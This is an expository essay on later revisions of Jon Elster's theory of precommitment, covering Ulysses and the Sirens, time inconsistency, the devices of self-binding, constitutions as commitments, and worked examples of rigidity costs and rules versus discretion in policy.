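# Later revisions of precommitment theory: the cost of rigidity, unforeseen contingencies and binding others

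## The first theory of rational self-binding

Precommitment, or self-binding, is when a person makes one of their own future choices more likely by removing the alternatives or attaching a penalty to them. People do this when they expect to choose badly later. A guest who hands over the car keys before the first drink has precommitted, and so has a shopper who leaves the credit card at home. The Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster made precommitment part of a theory of rational conduct in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He and others later revised the theory to recognize that constraints have drawbacks, that they end up applying in situations nobody foresaw, and that they often bind people other than those who adopted them. These revisions matter for any promise of future restraint, including those AI developers now publish about dangerous models.

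### Ulysses at the mast

Elster took his title from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. As Pelc (2026) retells the episode in *Ulysses Unbound*, Ulysses and his crew have spent a year on the island of the goddess Circe, and just before they sail she warns him about the Sirens. They enchant every man who hears them sing, and the bones of earlier listeners lie in heaps on the beach. Circe tells Ulysses to melt wax and stop his companions' ears with it. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew must tie him hand and foot, upright against the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) opened an essay on self-command with these instructions.

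Ulysses restrains both himself and his rowers. He asks to be tied up with ropes, and he decides to have the rowers' ears plugged with wax, which keeps them from hearing both the song that would lure them off course and his orders to turn the ship. Pelc asks his graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the instructions or the one who is begging. The answer is easy in the poem, because the begging Ulysses is under a spell. It is harder when someone is acting on an ordinary appetite or has changed his mind.

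### Why fewer options can be better

The request to be tied up makes no sense on the standard economic account of choice, in which a rational chooser ranks the available options and takes the best. An extra option can't make her worse off, because she ignores it if it is worse than her current favourite and gains by taking it if it is better. So if menu B contains everything on menu A, the best option on B is at least as good as the best on A, and nobody should pay to have an option removed.

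The argument is valid, but it assumes that whoever picks from the menu has the same ranking as whoever judged it beforehand. If the ranking changes in between, the person gets whatever the later ranking puts first, which may be a disaster by the earlier one. Before the voyage, Ulysses ranks going home above steering for the beach, but within earshot of the Sirens he ranks them the other way round. If both options are open, he steers for the beach and dies. If he can't steer for the beach, he goes home, which is what he wanted when he was in a state to judge.

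The economists Gul and Pesendorfer turned this into a test for whether something is a temptation. The test compares three arrangements: a smaller reward early, a larger reward later, and a choice between the two when the early date arrives. If a person strictly prefers the guaranteed later reward to the open choice, the early reward is a temptation, because its mere availability makes her worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer add that someone who cannot get rid of a temptation will either give in or find it unpleasant to resist. The case for binding therefore extends to people who are sure they would resist, who still have a reason to keep cigarettes out of the house.

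Simple arithmetic can make a person's rankings flip, even without any Sirens. Suppose a smoker is thinking about a party where a cigarette would be worth 50 units of satisfaction to her. If she doesn't smoke it, she would enjoy a run two days later, worth 80. Like most people, she discounts future rewards, and suppose she does so by dividing the value of each one by one plus the number of days she has to wait. This kind of discounting is steep for rewards that are close and shallow for those further away. Moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, while moving it from ten days away to eleven reduces its value by only about 8 per cent.

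| Days before the party | Cigarette at the party | Run two days after it | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.2 | the run |
| 3 | 12.5 | 13.3 | the run |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.0 | the cigarette |
| 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | the cigarette |

For more than a week she sincerely plans not to smoke. Two days before the party her preference reverses, and on the evening itself she prefers the cigarette by a wide margin, although she has learned nothing new about tobacco. This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when she makes it is no longer the one she prefers when the time comes to carry it out, though nothing unexpected has happened. Impatience alone does not cause it. If every day of waiting reduced the value by the same 10 per cent, the run would be worth 22.6 and the cigarette 17.4 ten days ahead, and 64.8 and 50 on the night, so she would stick to her plan without any help.

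A second kind of time inconsistency arises between people and does not depend on discounting. The pseudonymous blogger The Spectacled Avenger (2010), in *Jon Elster, "Ulysses and the Sirens"*, gives the example of Alice, who promises to do something costly for Bob later if he helps her first. Once Bob has helped, Alice gains nothing by keeping her costly promise. Bob foresees this and does not help, so both miss out on the exchange. A threat fails in the same way, because carrying it out would only add to the damage. In a single encounter, with no reputation at stake, Alice does better if she can bind herself in advance. Schelling made his name partly by working out what this meant for nuclear deterrence, where the equivalent of Ulysses's ropes is a launch mechanism that nobody can override.

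Elster had forerunners. The economist Robert Strotz showed in an article of 1955–56 that a person who does not discount the future at a constant rate will keep abandoning his plans, and that he can respond either by binding himself or by choosing, from the start, only among plans he will actually follow. Economists were slow to take up his work. Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes everyday forms of the same behaviour, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or letting a trusted friend police one's calories or cigarettes. The psychologist George Ainslie found in experiments that laboratory animals, too, can learn to commit themselves in advance. He also collected older cases, and in *Commitment Passage* (1992) he cites the ancient physician Galen, who advised anyone struggling with his passions to find a person who would point out his every error. Elster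 credited Strotz and Ainslie with laying the foundations.

### Being weak and knowing it

Elster gave such behaviour a place within the theory of rationality. His essay on Ulysses first appeared in 1977 in the journal *Social Science Information*, according to the bibliography published by the Collège de France (2009), and became the core of the book two years later. The philosopher Christina Rothwell (2025) quotes its central passage in *Ulysses Rebound*. Elster wrote in that passage that Ulysses was not fully rational, because a rational creature would not need the ropes, but that he did not simply follow whatever he happened to want at the time either. Ulysses reached indirectly the end that a rational person would have reached directly, and his predicament, "being weak and knowing it", called for a theory of imperfect rationality.

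Elster's account mattered to social science, which usually explains an action by showing that the person had good reasons for it, given what they wanted and believed. *Ulysses rebound* (2002), a review of Elster's later work, points out that this approach leaves social scientists with nothing to say about irrational people. A smoker who flushes a full pack down the toilet looks irrational both for wanting to smoke and for destroying what she paid for. Elster's account makes sense of her destroying the pack as a response to her desire to smoke.

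He gave five criteria that any definition would have to meet, but no finished definition. His running example, the smoker who wants to quit, shows how strict each criterion is.

Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now in order to raise the probability of carrying out another later. A smoker who throws her pack away on Sunday so that she will not smoke on Monday has bound herself. A smoker who accidentally leaves her pack at home may smoke just as little on Monday, but she has not bound herself, because she did not do it for that purpose. Elster requires only that the probability go up, so a device that sometimes fails can still count.

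The next condition is that an act which changes a person's later options does not count as binding if the new set of options includes everything in the old one. A smoker who saves up for a course of treatment has widened her future choices, so she is investing rather than binding herself. Verbeek (2007) is stricter, requiring the options left after the act to be a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had. Rothwell is stricter again and requires something close to irreversibility. On her reading, a person who abuses prescription pills does not precommit by leaving them in another room, but would by asking the pharmacist to hand out a few at a time. Elster's wording seems to require less. A smoker who bets her friends that she will not smoke can still reach for a cigarette, but she can no longer smoke and keep her money. If penalties of this kind did not qualify, much of what people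 ordinarily call precommitment would be excluded.

Elster's third and most distinctive criterion is that the decision must set up some causal process in the outside world. A smoker who hands her pack to a friend meets it, but one who only vows on New Year's Eve to quit does not. Elster wanted to exclude such vows, which he called "decisions to decide". One reason is that a person who has broken a vow five times should expect to break it again, so it would be irrational for her to rely on her will when she knows it will be weak. Verbeek finds a deeper reason in how Elster understands preference. If preferring to smoke just *is* choosing to smoke when offered the chance, then nobody can choose against their preference of the moment, and a vow cannot make them do so. The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that vows can never work, while Rothwell reports that Elster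 thought steeling oneself tended to achieve little but was not always doomed. Someone who believes that people can and do keep resolutions while wanting to break them can accept Elster's pessimism about vows as a rule of thumb and still think he defined self-binding too narrowly.

The fourth requirement is that binding must meet less resistance than the later choice would have met without it. For the smoker this is mostly a matter of timing, since throwing away the pack just after a cigarette is easier than refusing one at midnight among smoking friends. If she decides instead to train her willpower by going to the gym every morning, and the gym takes as much willpower as quitting, her plan fails the requirement. Rothwell's example of a plan that passes is smoking a few cigarettes fewer each week. This plan less clearly meets the requirement of an outside process, because a smoker who rations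 her own cigarettes has to decide again every day. If a friend held the packs, it would meet both requirements.

Last, binding must be an act, not an omission. Elster conceded that the line is hard to draw. A smoker who throws out her cigarettes has clearly acted. Rothwell also counts the smoker who runs out and refuses to buy more, but not buying seems to be an omission, and it qualifies only if the refusal is deliberate. Elster insisted on an act because someone's preference for staying in a state is no evidence that they would have entered it freely from elsewhere. A smoker who lands in a hospital ward where smoking is forbidden, and gets used to it, may be glad of the ban, but she did not impose it on herself. Elster applied the same reasoning to upbringing. Almost any education can produce adults who approve of it, so their approval does not justify what their parents did.

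The criteria define when a person has bound herself, but they do not require her earlier judgment to be the better one. Whether she was right to bind herself depends on the assumption, natural for Ulysses and for most smokers, that a person sees more clearly before the temptation than during it. The Spectacled Avenger questions the earlier self's authority on ethical grounds. Some writers treat a human being as a series of successive selves. Taken literally, this makes self-binding look like one person restricting another, and it is hard to say what right the earlier self has to limit the later one. He also doubts that people are divided in this way, since nobody would go to such trouble to govern a future self whom they did not regard as themselves. This is a fair reply to the charge of tyranny, but it leaves open the possibility that the earlier self, though the same person, is mistaken.

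### Options, character, information

Beyond the criteria, Elster sorted the techniques of self-management by what they act on, again with quitting smoking in view.

- **Options.** The smoker can restrict what is physically possible, by spending a month in a cabin far from any shop. She can also change the rewards, by making a public bet that she will quit. The Spectacled Avenger's version is a hefty side bet with friends, which gives the later self a financial incentive to stay off tobacco.
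- **Character.** She can try to strengthen her willpower, or change what she wants, for instance by learning to associate smoke with nausea until it disgusts her.
- **Information.** She can work on her beliefs, perhaps by dwelling on the most frightening account of lung disease she can find. Schelling's latecomers do something similar when they set their watches a few minutes fast. Or she can avoid the signals that set off the craving, and stay away from the party.

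Homer's story uses two of these devices, since the ropes limit Ulysses' options and the wax limits the crew's information. Seneca's *On Anger* gives an old example of protecting oneself by ignorance. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters that men of doubtful loyalty had written to his rival Pompey, and he burned them rather than risk becoming angry.

This list is wider than the definition. Building up willpower is a technique of self-management, but on Elster's account it is not self-binding unless it works through something outside the person. The Spectacled Avenger, who separates binding through character from binding through outside devices, thinks the difference can be overstated, because a person's inner principles often began as parental rewards and punishments. By insisting on an outside device, Elster gained a case where success does not depend on the faculty that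 is failing. His essay ends with mild regret that "the sense of adventure" may be lost.

### An electorate that binds itself

The comparison between Ulysses and political life is much older than Elster. Spinoza remarked that kings follow Ulysses' example when they instruct their judges to apply the law even against later royal commands. Elster took up the comparison while surveying how societies might deal with their own inconstancy. He argued that a direct democracy, in which citizens vote on everything or can recall their representatives at any moment, will tend towards zig-zag policies and will keep reopening past plans. He considered ancient remedies that the historian Moses Finley had discussed: ostracism, by which the Athenians voted to send a man into exile, and the *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution for proposing an unlawful decree.

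Then, in no more than a paragraph, he suggested that periodic elections could be understood in the same way. Voters who can replace their government only every few years cannot act on each passing mood, so elections are, on this interpretation, "the electorate's method of binding itself and of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness".

Fixed election dates create their own temptation for politicians, who can put unpopular measures at the start of the term and popular ones just before the vote. Elster borrowed the economist Assar Lindbeck's remedy of holding elections at random intervals, so that no government knows when the next one will be. Elster thought the electorate could use random elections to bind both itself and its politicians.

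Elster was aware that the suggestion depended heavily on the word "itself". In the same discussion he described a paradox of democracy, in which each generation wants to be free to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound and no legitimate right to bind those who follow. Reading elections as self-binding also fits poorly with his own requirement of an act, not an omission. Most voters inherit their electoral system, and leaving it in place is little evidence of whether they would have chosen it. In 1979 Elster wrote only that elections "could be interpreted" this way, and in 2000 he withdrew the suggestion as a mistake.

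## What it takes to be bound

Two decades after his first essay, Elster returned to self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's article. He wrote in the preface that he wanted a more systematic analysis, and he built it on a distinction between reasons and devices for precommitment. A reason is the trouble a person expects, such as a fit of anger, and a device is what she uses against it, such as a locked door. In 1979 he had treated self-binding mainly as a remedy for weakness of will. In the new book he covered more kinds of trouble, and he was much less sure that a whole society can be bound at all.

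### Five reasons and eight devices

Elster gives five reasons why an individual might precommit. The oldest is passion, a word he uses broadly to include drunkenness and craving as well as anger and love. A man who knows he writes cruel messages when he is upset might leave his phone with a neighbour before he opens a letter from his former wife.

Self-interest is another reason, because it can pull a person away from what she thinks is fair. A minister who will have to regulate banks may hand her shares to a trustee who never tells her what she owns. The two kinds of time inconsistency are reasons too. One comes from hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that made the smoker change her mind two days before the party. A worker who discounts in this way can put his savings in a pension fund that stays locked until he is 65. The other arises in dealings with other people. Alice's promise alone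 did not move Bob, but she could sign a contract that makes the promise expensive to break.

The fifth reason is that a person expects her preferences to change permanently. A student with strong political convictions might give her inheritance irrevocably to a cause because she expects to be more conservative and less generous at fifty. Her case is harder to defend than Ulysses', because at fifty she will be calm and well informed, and may sincerely think she was a fool as a student. Unlike someone who binds himself against drink and can expect to agree with his decision again the next morning, she does not expect to return to her earlier view.

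The table gives an example of each of the eight devices. The examples of the conquistador and the dieter come from *Institutional commitments and democracy*, by the political scientist Sánchez-Cuenca (1997).

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the option | Hernán Cortés sinks his boats, so that neither he nor his men can withdraw from Mexico |
| Attach a cost | A dieter authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5 per cent for every kilo he gains in a month |
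| Set up a reward | A student gives a friend some money and gets it back in instalments as she finishes her chapters |
| Create a delay | A gambler asks his bank to hold every large withdrawal for two days |
| Change preferences | A man hires a hypnotist to make him dislike chocolate |
| Invest in bargaining power | A union builds up a strike fund before wage talks begin |
| Stay ignorant | A diner asks the waiter not to bring the dessert menu |
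| Induce a passion | A tenant works himself into a rage before he faces his landlord |

The reason for binding oneself largely determines which device will work. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, notes that emotions tend to fade quickly, so almost any obstacle to acting at once ought to help against them. Public authorities count on this when they make people wait before certain important decisions, but Elster observes that people rarely impose delays on themselves to counteract passion, and suggests that they may lack the technology. Delay also helps against hyperbolic discounting. If the smoker had to order her cigarette ten days before the party, she would choose the run. A waiting period does nothing against a lasting change of preferences, since the fifty-year-old will be just as conservative at the end of it.

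Anger appears on both lists. People precommit against it, Elster writes, but they also "precommit themselves to anger to get their way". Suppose the tenant threatens to move out unless the landlord repairs the heating, though moving would be worse for him than a cold winter. If the landlord thinks the tenant is calculating, he will ignore the threat. But if the tenant is visibly furious, he may leave anyway, so the landlord is better off making the repair. Anger then does for the tenant what a contract would do for Alice. Few people can summon real anger on demand, however, and using it is risky because a man angry enough to be believed may be too angry to accept a reasonable offer. Precommitting to anger also fits poorly with the 1979 criteria, which required a process in the outside world.

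No device helps someone who keeps putting off using it. In the last chapter of the book, Elster says that the smoker who wants to quit and the person who thinks he ought to save for old age are both prone to procrastination, and he quotes the prayer "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet." Throwing out the packet is a small sacrifice, but it has to be made today, so the smoker's discounting discourages it just as it discourages the run.

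### Impossible or merely harder

Some of the eight devices make an action impossible, while others only make it harder or more expensive. In *Ulysses Rebound*, his 2002 review of Elster's book in *Economics and Philosophy*, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro reserves "binding" for the first kind and calls the second "constraining". The ropes bound Ulysses, but a bet with friends only constrains a smoker. Sánchez-Cuenca, following the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, describes the same contrast using the payoff table from game theory. A player can delete a row of the table or burn some of the winnings in it. Deleting the row takes away his discretion, or freedom to decide when the time comes, while burning the winnings only changes what his choices are worth.

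A constraint holds only as long as it outweighs the temptation. On the evening of the party, the smoker values the cigarette at 50 and the run at 26.7. If she has to pay a fine of 25 on the spot, the cigarette is worth only 25 to her, and she just keeps to her plan. If the same fine is due the next day, she discounts it to 12.5, as she discounts everything else, and she smokes. A fine due the next day would have to be about 47 to stop her. If her craving is stronger than she expected and the cigarette is worth 60, even the fine of 25 on the spot will fail. A locked door would hold in all of these cases, but it would also trap her in an emergency such as a fire, which is why people who could have a lock often choose a fine.

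### Nothing outside society

Elster's change of mind about constitutions depends on the same distinction. As Rothwell reports, Elster argued in 2000 that an individual can entrust his will to forces beyond his control, whereas "there is nothing external to society". A drinker can give his keys to somebody who stays sober. But if a government and enough of its citizens want to break the constitution, the judges, police and soldiers who would have to stop them belong to the same society. Elster allowed an exception for international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But he thought that even these could only make it more costly for a country to go back on its commitments, which in Shapiro's terms constrains the country without binding it.

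Elster saw a further difficulty in amendment. A constitution that nobody can change will sooner or later forbid something sensible, and people will be tempted to ignore it. Framers therefore include an amendment procedure, but that procedure can be used to permit anything the constitution forbids. Elster wrote that if they try to stop the constitution from becoming a suicide pact, it may stop working as "a suicide prevention device".

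Declaring a rule unchangeable isn't enough to make it binding. Article 79 of the German constitution puts certain fundamental provisions beyond amendment, but Sánchez-Cuenca argues that parliament could amend Article 79 first and the protected provisions afterwards. A constitutional lawyer might reply that the protection implicitly covers Article 79 as well. That would not answer Sánchez-Cuenca's second argument, which is that rules are a "soft" technology because they depend on what people expect of each other. A constitution, he says, becomes void if enough people decide that it is.

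While the American constitution was being ratified, James Madison warned in number 48 of the *Federalist Papers* against relying on "parchment barriers" to keep the branches of government apart. He argued that experience in the states had shown that people greatly overrated them.

### Ropes and duties

Shapiro thinks this argument confuses two kinds of precommitment. Causal precommitment works as the ropes did, by changing what a person can do or the consequences of doing it. Normative precommitment works by creating a duty, as promises, contracts and laws that bind their makers do. When Elster writes about individuals, he is mostly concerned with the causal kind. Shapiro charges that when Elster turns to constitutions, he moves to the normative kind as if the two were the same. A president who ignores the constitution has still broken a duty, just as a broken promise was still a promise,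 so his ability to ignore it does not show that it failed to commit him in the normative sense. A constitution can also create duties without changing what anybody does.

In practice the two are harder to separate than Homer's ropes suggest. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose argument Rothwell examines, considered a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The arrangement works only if the friend agrees to keep the keys and is still willing to do so later that night, and the drinker doesn't control the friend's judgment. Rothwell replies that losing control is exactly what the drinker wanted. This answers the complaint about control, but Waldron is still right that the arrangement depends on the friend's judgment. Even Ulysses depended on his sailors to keep obeying his first order after he gave a second. Much individual self-binding already depends on a duty that someone else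 accepts.

Shapiro argues that a duty can bind a person as a rope does, because accepting a rule narrows what is feasible for her. Breaking the rule is no longer among the actions she can choose, so she does not weigh it against the benefits of breaking it each time they conflict. On this account, a judge who has accepted that she must apply statutes she dislikes can't bring herself to defy one as long as she accepts that rule. She doesn't consider defiance and then reject it because the scandal would be too damaging.

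This would explain why most officials follow most rules even when nobody enforces them. But it covers only officials who accept the constitution, and the ones a constitution most needs to restrain are those who never accepted it or who stop accepting it under pressure. It also readmits something close to the New Year's vows that Elster excluded in 1979, because the constraint is now inside the person whose later conduct is in doubt.

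### What holds paper rules in place

If acceptance can fail, something else has to explain why governments so often obey constitutions that they could override. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses. Why, for example, would a popular president respect limits on a war that he and most of the country think vital? The usual answer is that courts enforce the constitution and the separation of powers makes it hard to change course. Levinson objects that this does not explain why a court should be harder to override than the promise it protects. He looks instead for the mechanisms that entrench an arrangement so that it can survive people who oppose it.

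Coordination is one such mechanism. Suppose a president orders the army and the civil service to help him stay in office after his term ends. Each official will refuse if she expects at least a third of the others to refuse. Otherwise she will go along, because she doesn't want to be sacked alone. It is then stable for everybody to go along or for everybody to refuse, and which happens depends on what the officials expect of each other. If the constitution gives the date on which the term ends, every official knows what counts as a breach, and knows that the others know it too. This gives her much more reason to expect a general refusal, even though the date has no force of its own. Sánchez-Cuenca describes the same effect more generally, saying that a commitment selects one of several stable outcomes and makes it very difficult to move to another.

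This partly answers Elster. Although nothing is external to a society as a whole, much is external to any one president, above all how he can expect everyone else to act. The mechanism is weaker when the rule is vague, because officials who disagree about whether it has been breached can't count on each other to refuse. It also works for bad constitutions as well as good ones, and can keep an unjust one in place for generations.

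Rothwell answers Elster by citing his own 1979 book, in which he considered physical restraint impossible in most cases or too great a sacrifice. He named changing one's own preferences and changing the rewards through a public side bet, such as telling one's friends that one was going to stop smoking, as the most important strategies. A smoker who has done this can still smoke, but not "without any sarcastic comments", and Elster counted the loss of that option as a real change in what was open to her. Rothwell thinks he had forgotten this by 2000. When he asked whether constitutions bind, he looked for the kind of restraint that comes from going for a long walk in the mountains with no cigarettes, and he didn't find it.

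She is right that a constitution should not be ruled out as precommitment merely because it can't physically restrain legislators. If a bet with friends is precommitment, then so is a rule that exposes a government to public outcry if it infringes a right. But the smoker's friends are outside the smoker and have no craving of their own, while the people who would have to protest belong to the society that the constitution is meant to restrain, and they may want what the government wants. Coordination helps explain whether they will protest, which side bets alone cannot do.

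### Binding in the heat of the moment

In the traditional picture of precommitment, a person who is calm protects himself against what he will do later in a passion. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". In an article for lawyers, *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) complicates this picture by pointing out that people may also be in a passion when they bind themselves. A father who is furious with his son can sign an irrevocable deed that gives the family house to charity. Like Ulysses, he has removed an option, but the deed prevents him from reversing an angry decision the next week, when his judgment is clearer.

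Constitutions are especially exposed to this danger. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that a two-thirds majority, which is hard to assemble in ordinary times, may come within reach during an economic crisis, after a war or at the end of a dictatorship. He regards this as a strength because opponents will seldom be able to gather the same majority to repeal the rule, which makes the commitment more credible. But citizens are also likely to be frightened or angry at such times, so a country may find it easiest to entrench a rule when it is least able to judge one calmly.

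Elster's article also distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. Precommitment is strategic when it is meant to change what other people do, as Alice's contract would change what Bob does. The smoker's is non-strategic, and it would make sense even if she lived alone on an island. She can lock up her cigarettes without telling anyone, and the lock will still work. A strategic precommitment works only if the people it is meant to influence know about it. If Cortés had sunk his boats at night and kept it from his men, he would have taken on all the danger without making them fight any harder.

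Strategic binding also does not presuppose that anything will be wrong with the later self. Alice would be acting rationally if she broke her promise to Bob. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that a strategic commitment can make both sides better off, as an enforceable contract does, or simply move gains from one side to the other. For example, a negotiator who convinces his opponent that he cannot go below a certain price turns the talks into a take-it-or-leave-it offer and gets a larger share.

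### When the Sirens are already singing

Most government commitments are at least partly strategic, and governments make them by passing rules. In a Juan March Institute working paper, Sánchez-Cuenca argues that such commitments involve three trade-offs.

Commitments face a trade-off between being easy to make and being believable. A party that can pass a law overnight can also repeal it overnight, while divided power makes a law hard to repeal but also hard to pass. In 1985 the United States Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if the government spent more than it took in. Congress exempted some crucial programmes, altered the schedule of cuts in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was 265 billion dollars. Constitutions can escape this trade-off, because some countries require only a simple majority to adopt one but a much larger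 majority to amend it.

A government faces another trade-off when it delegates a decision, as when it makes the central bank independent. If it keeps tight control of the bank, the pressures that led it to make bad decisions will still reach the bank through the government. If it gives up control, the bank may use its powers against the government's wishes. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks giving up some control can work. For example, four years after Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, which he considers a mistake, it allowed the president to negotiate tariff cuts of up to 50 per cent, but only for three years, after which the president had to ask Congress again.

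The last trade-off is that the more a government needs a commitment, the less likely the commitment is to solve its problem. Sánchez-Cuenca takes this argument, which is central to the comparison with Ulysses, from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, but governments are usually already under pressure when they commit themselves, and the forces that push them towards bad everyday decisions also push them towards bad commitments. Suppose a new government wants to stop subsidising a loss-making state mine. If it ties its hands at once, for instance by relying on European rules that forbid such subsidies, it has made a good commitment. If it waits, the miners suspect what is coming and strike, and the conflict turns violent. The government can then restore order only by promising more subsidies, and because the miners don't trust its promises,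 it has to bind itself to pay them for years, which effectively holds it to the wrong policy.

The argument is strong where pressure causes the trouble, but the trouble can have other causes. Sánchez-Cuenca reports Elster's reply that a politician who cares only about the general welfare may still have reason to break a promise once other people have relied on it. He can make a good commitment because nothing need distort his judgment when he makes it. The same holds for a group whose members would each prefer to let the others pay for something they all want. They all gain from a rule that makes everyone pay, so the temptation to shirk gives them no reason to write a bad rule.

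Past experience of a temptation can even help a person bind himself against it. Sánchez-Cuenca draws on a study of seventeenth-century England by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. A king who can seize money at will does better over the years if he restrains himself, because his subjects will then cooperate with him. But he knows from earlier wars that when he is desperate for funds he will care only about the present and seize them anyway. So in peacetime, when he remembers the temptation but doesn't feel it, he binds himself not to seize money in the next war. Peacetime is also when he feels the least need to do this, and if he puts it off, as the smoker puts off throwing out her packet, the next war may begin before he has acted.

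## The cost of a rigid rule

A king who binds himself in peacetime never to seize his subjects' money may later face an invasion with no other way to pay an army. If he would seize the money even with a clear head, the rule harms the country he meant to protect. That harm is a rigidity cost, the loss from following a rule when an undistorted decision-maker with current information would have chosen otherwise. If the king wants the money only because he is panicking, there is no rigidity cost, because the rule is meant to stop him from acting on panic.

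Ulysses lost nothing by being unable to change his mind, because nothing he could have learned at the mast would have made it wise to land on the Sirens' beach. Most people who bind themselves are less sure of the future. A rule set now protects them from their own distorted judgment later, but it also stops them from acting on what they learn in the meantime. Whether a rule is better than discretion depends on how much their judgment will be distorted compared with how much they stand to learn.

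### The whole supply, a fixed dose or an upper limit

The patient who abuses his painkillers asks the pharmacist to hold them. His daily dose is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that any doctor would advise. The right dose, θ, depends on how bad the pain is that day. When he talks to the pharmacist, he knows only that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. On the day, he will know θ exactly, but his craving will make him want θ + b, where b is the size of the distortion. The loss from a wrong dose is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 and an error of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16.

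If the pharmacist hands over the whole supply, the patient has full discretion. He takes b too much every day, so he loses b² a day. The loss doesn't depend on how much the pain varies, because he always adjusts his dose to it.

If the pharmacist instead gives him the same dose every day, the best dose is ½, the average of the right doses. It is right on a day of medium severity and off by ½ on the mildest and worst days. The average squared error, (θ − ½)², is 1/12, or about 0.083. All of this is rigidity cost, and the strength of the craving doesn't affect it. The fixed dose is better than the whole supply only if b² is more than 1/12, so b must exceed about 0.29. A patient whose craving adds 0.2 should therefore prefer the whole supply, although he knows he will take too much every day.

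The number 0.29 is the standard deviation of θ, a measure of how widely it is spread around its average. For any distribution, the average loss from a fixed rule set at the average equals the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, so a fixed rule beats discretion when the bias is larger than the standard deviation of the right action. If the pain varied twice as much, so that the right dose could fall anywhere on a scale two units long, the variance would be 1/3 and the break-even bias about 0.58. Someone with strong temptations may therefore be right to stay free even when someone with milder ones is right to bind himself, if the first person's circumstances vary much more.

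The pharmacist can also set an upper limit, c, and let the patient take whatever he likes below it. On days when θ is less than c − b, the limit doesn't affect him and he errs by b. On all other days he takes c and errs by the difference between c and θ. Adding up the two groups of days gives an average loss of

(c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As c rises, this changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The same result follows without calculus. The limit binds only on days when θ lies between c − b and 1, and on those days it works as a fixed dose. The best fixed dose for those days is the average of their right doses, (c − b + 1)/2. Setting c equal to this average gives c = 1 − b.

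With that limit, the average loss is b² − 4b³/3 for b up to ½. At b = ½ the limit is also ½ and binds every day, so it is the same as the fixed dose.

| Craving (b) | Whole supply | Fixed dose of ½ | Limit of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

For any craving between 0 and ½, the limit is better than both alternatives. When b is 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and it binds on the two days in five when the right dose is above 0.6. On half of those days he still takes too much, but less than he would have without the limit. The dose is too low only when θ is above 0.8, which happens one day in five. Those days add 0.0027 to the average loss, less than a tenth of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from the craving on days when the limit does not bind.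 The best rule for a mild distortion therefore tolerates most of it, because eliminating it would cause a greater loss than the distortion does. When b is 0.4, the days when the dose is too low account for more than a quarter of the total loss.

Limits can leave room for judgment even when the distortion is severe, if they apply to the total rather than to each choice separately. Suppose the patient takes two medicines, each with its own right dose and each with a craving of ½ or more. Separate limits would in effect fix each dose at ½, with a combined loss of 0.167. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a single budget works better, where the patient may take 1 unit in total and decide how to divide it. His craving pushes both doses up equally, so it does not distort the division, and the combined loss falls by half, to 0.083.

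### A rule where nothing unexpected happens

Economists compared rules with discretion in public policy long before they applied the comparison to people with cravings. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the argument for monetary rules was weak until 1977 because officials with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy without a rule. Milton Friedman had argued for rules in 1948, but his argument relied on officials not knowing how strongly or how soon their measures would work.

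Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that discretion does harm even when officials know exactly what their measures will do. Their first example is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to have army engineers protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build unless the law forbids it. Patents address a similar problem. After someone has invented a product, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, many would not invent. Both cases have the same structure as Alice's promise to Bob.

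Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment drops below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the normal rate is 5 per cent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of unemployment. If everyone expects zero inflation, officials can deliver it, for a loss of 25, or allow 2.5 per cent, which cuts unemployment to 2.5 per cent and the loss to 12.5. An official who cares about the public will choose 2.5. But workers and firms can work this out too, so they will expect 2.5 per cent and build it into wages, after which the official's best choice is 3.75. Expectations settle only at 5 per cent, where the official no longer gains by going higher. Unemployment is then 5 per cent, the same as without inflation, and the loss is 50. A rule that guaranteed zero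 inflation would have kept the loss at 25.

Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households, where nobody is greedy and the official considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, contrasts this with cases where citizens' complaints are easy to understand because the government is a despot or people's goals conflict. The problem arises because nothing makes tomorrow's officials take into account how their policy, once people expect it, affects what people do today. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes this as the key insight of their article, applicable to many policy decisions, such as setting tax rates.

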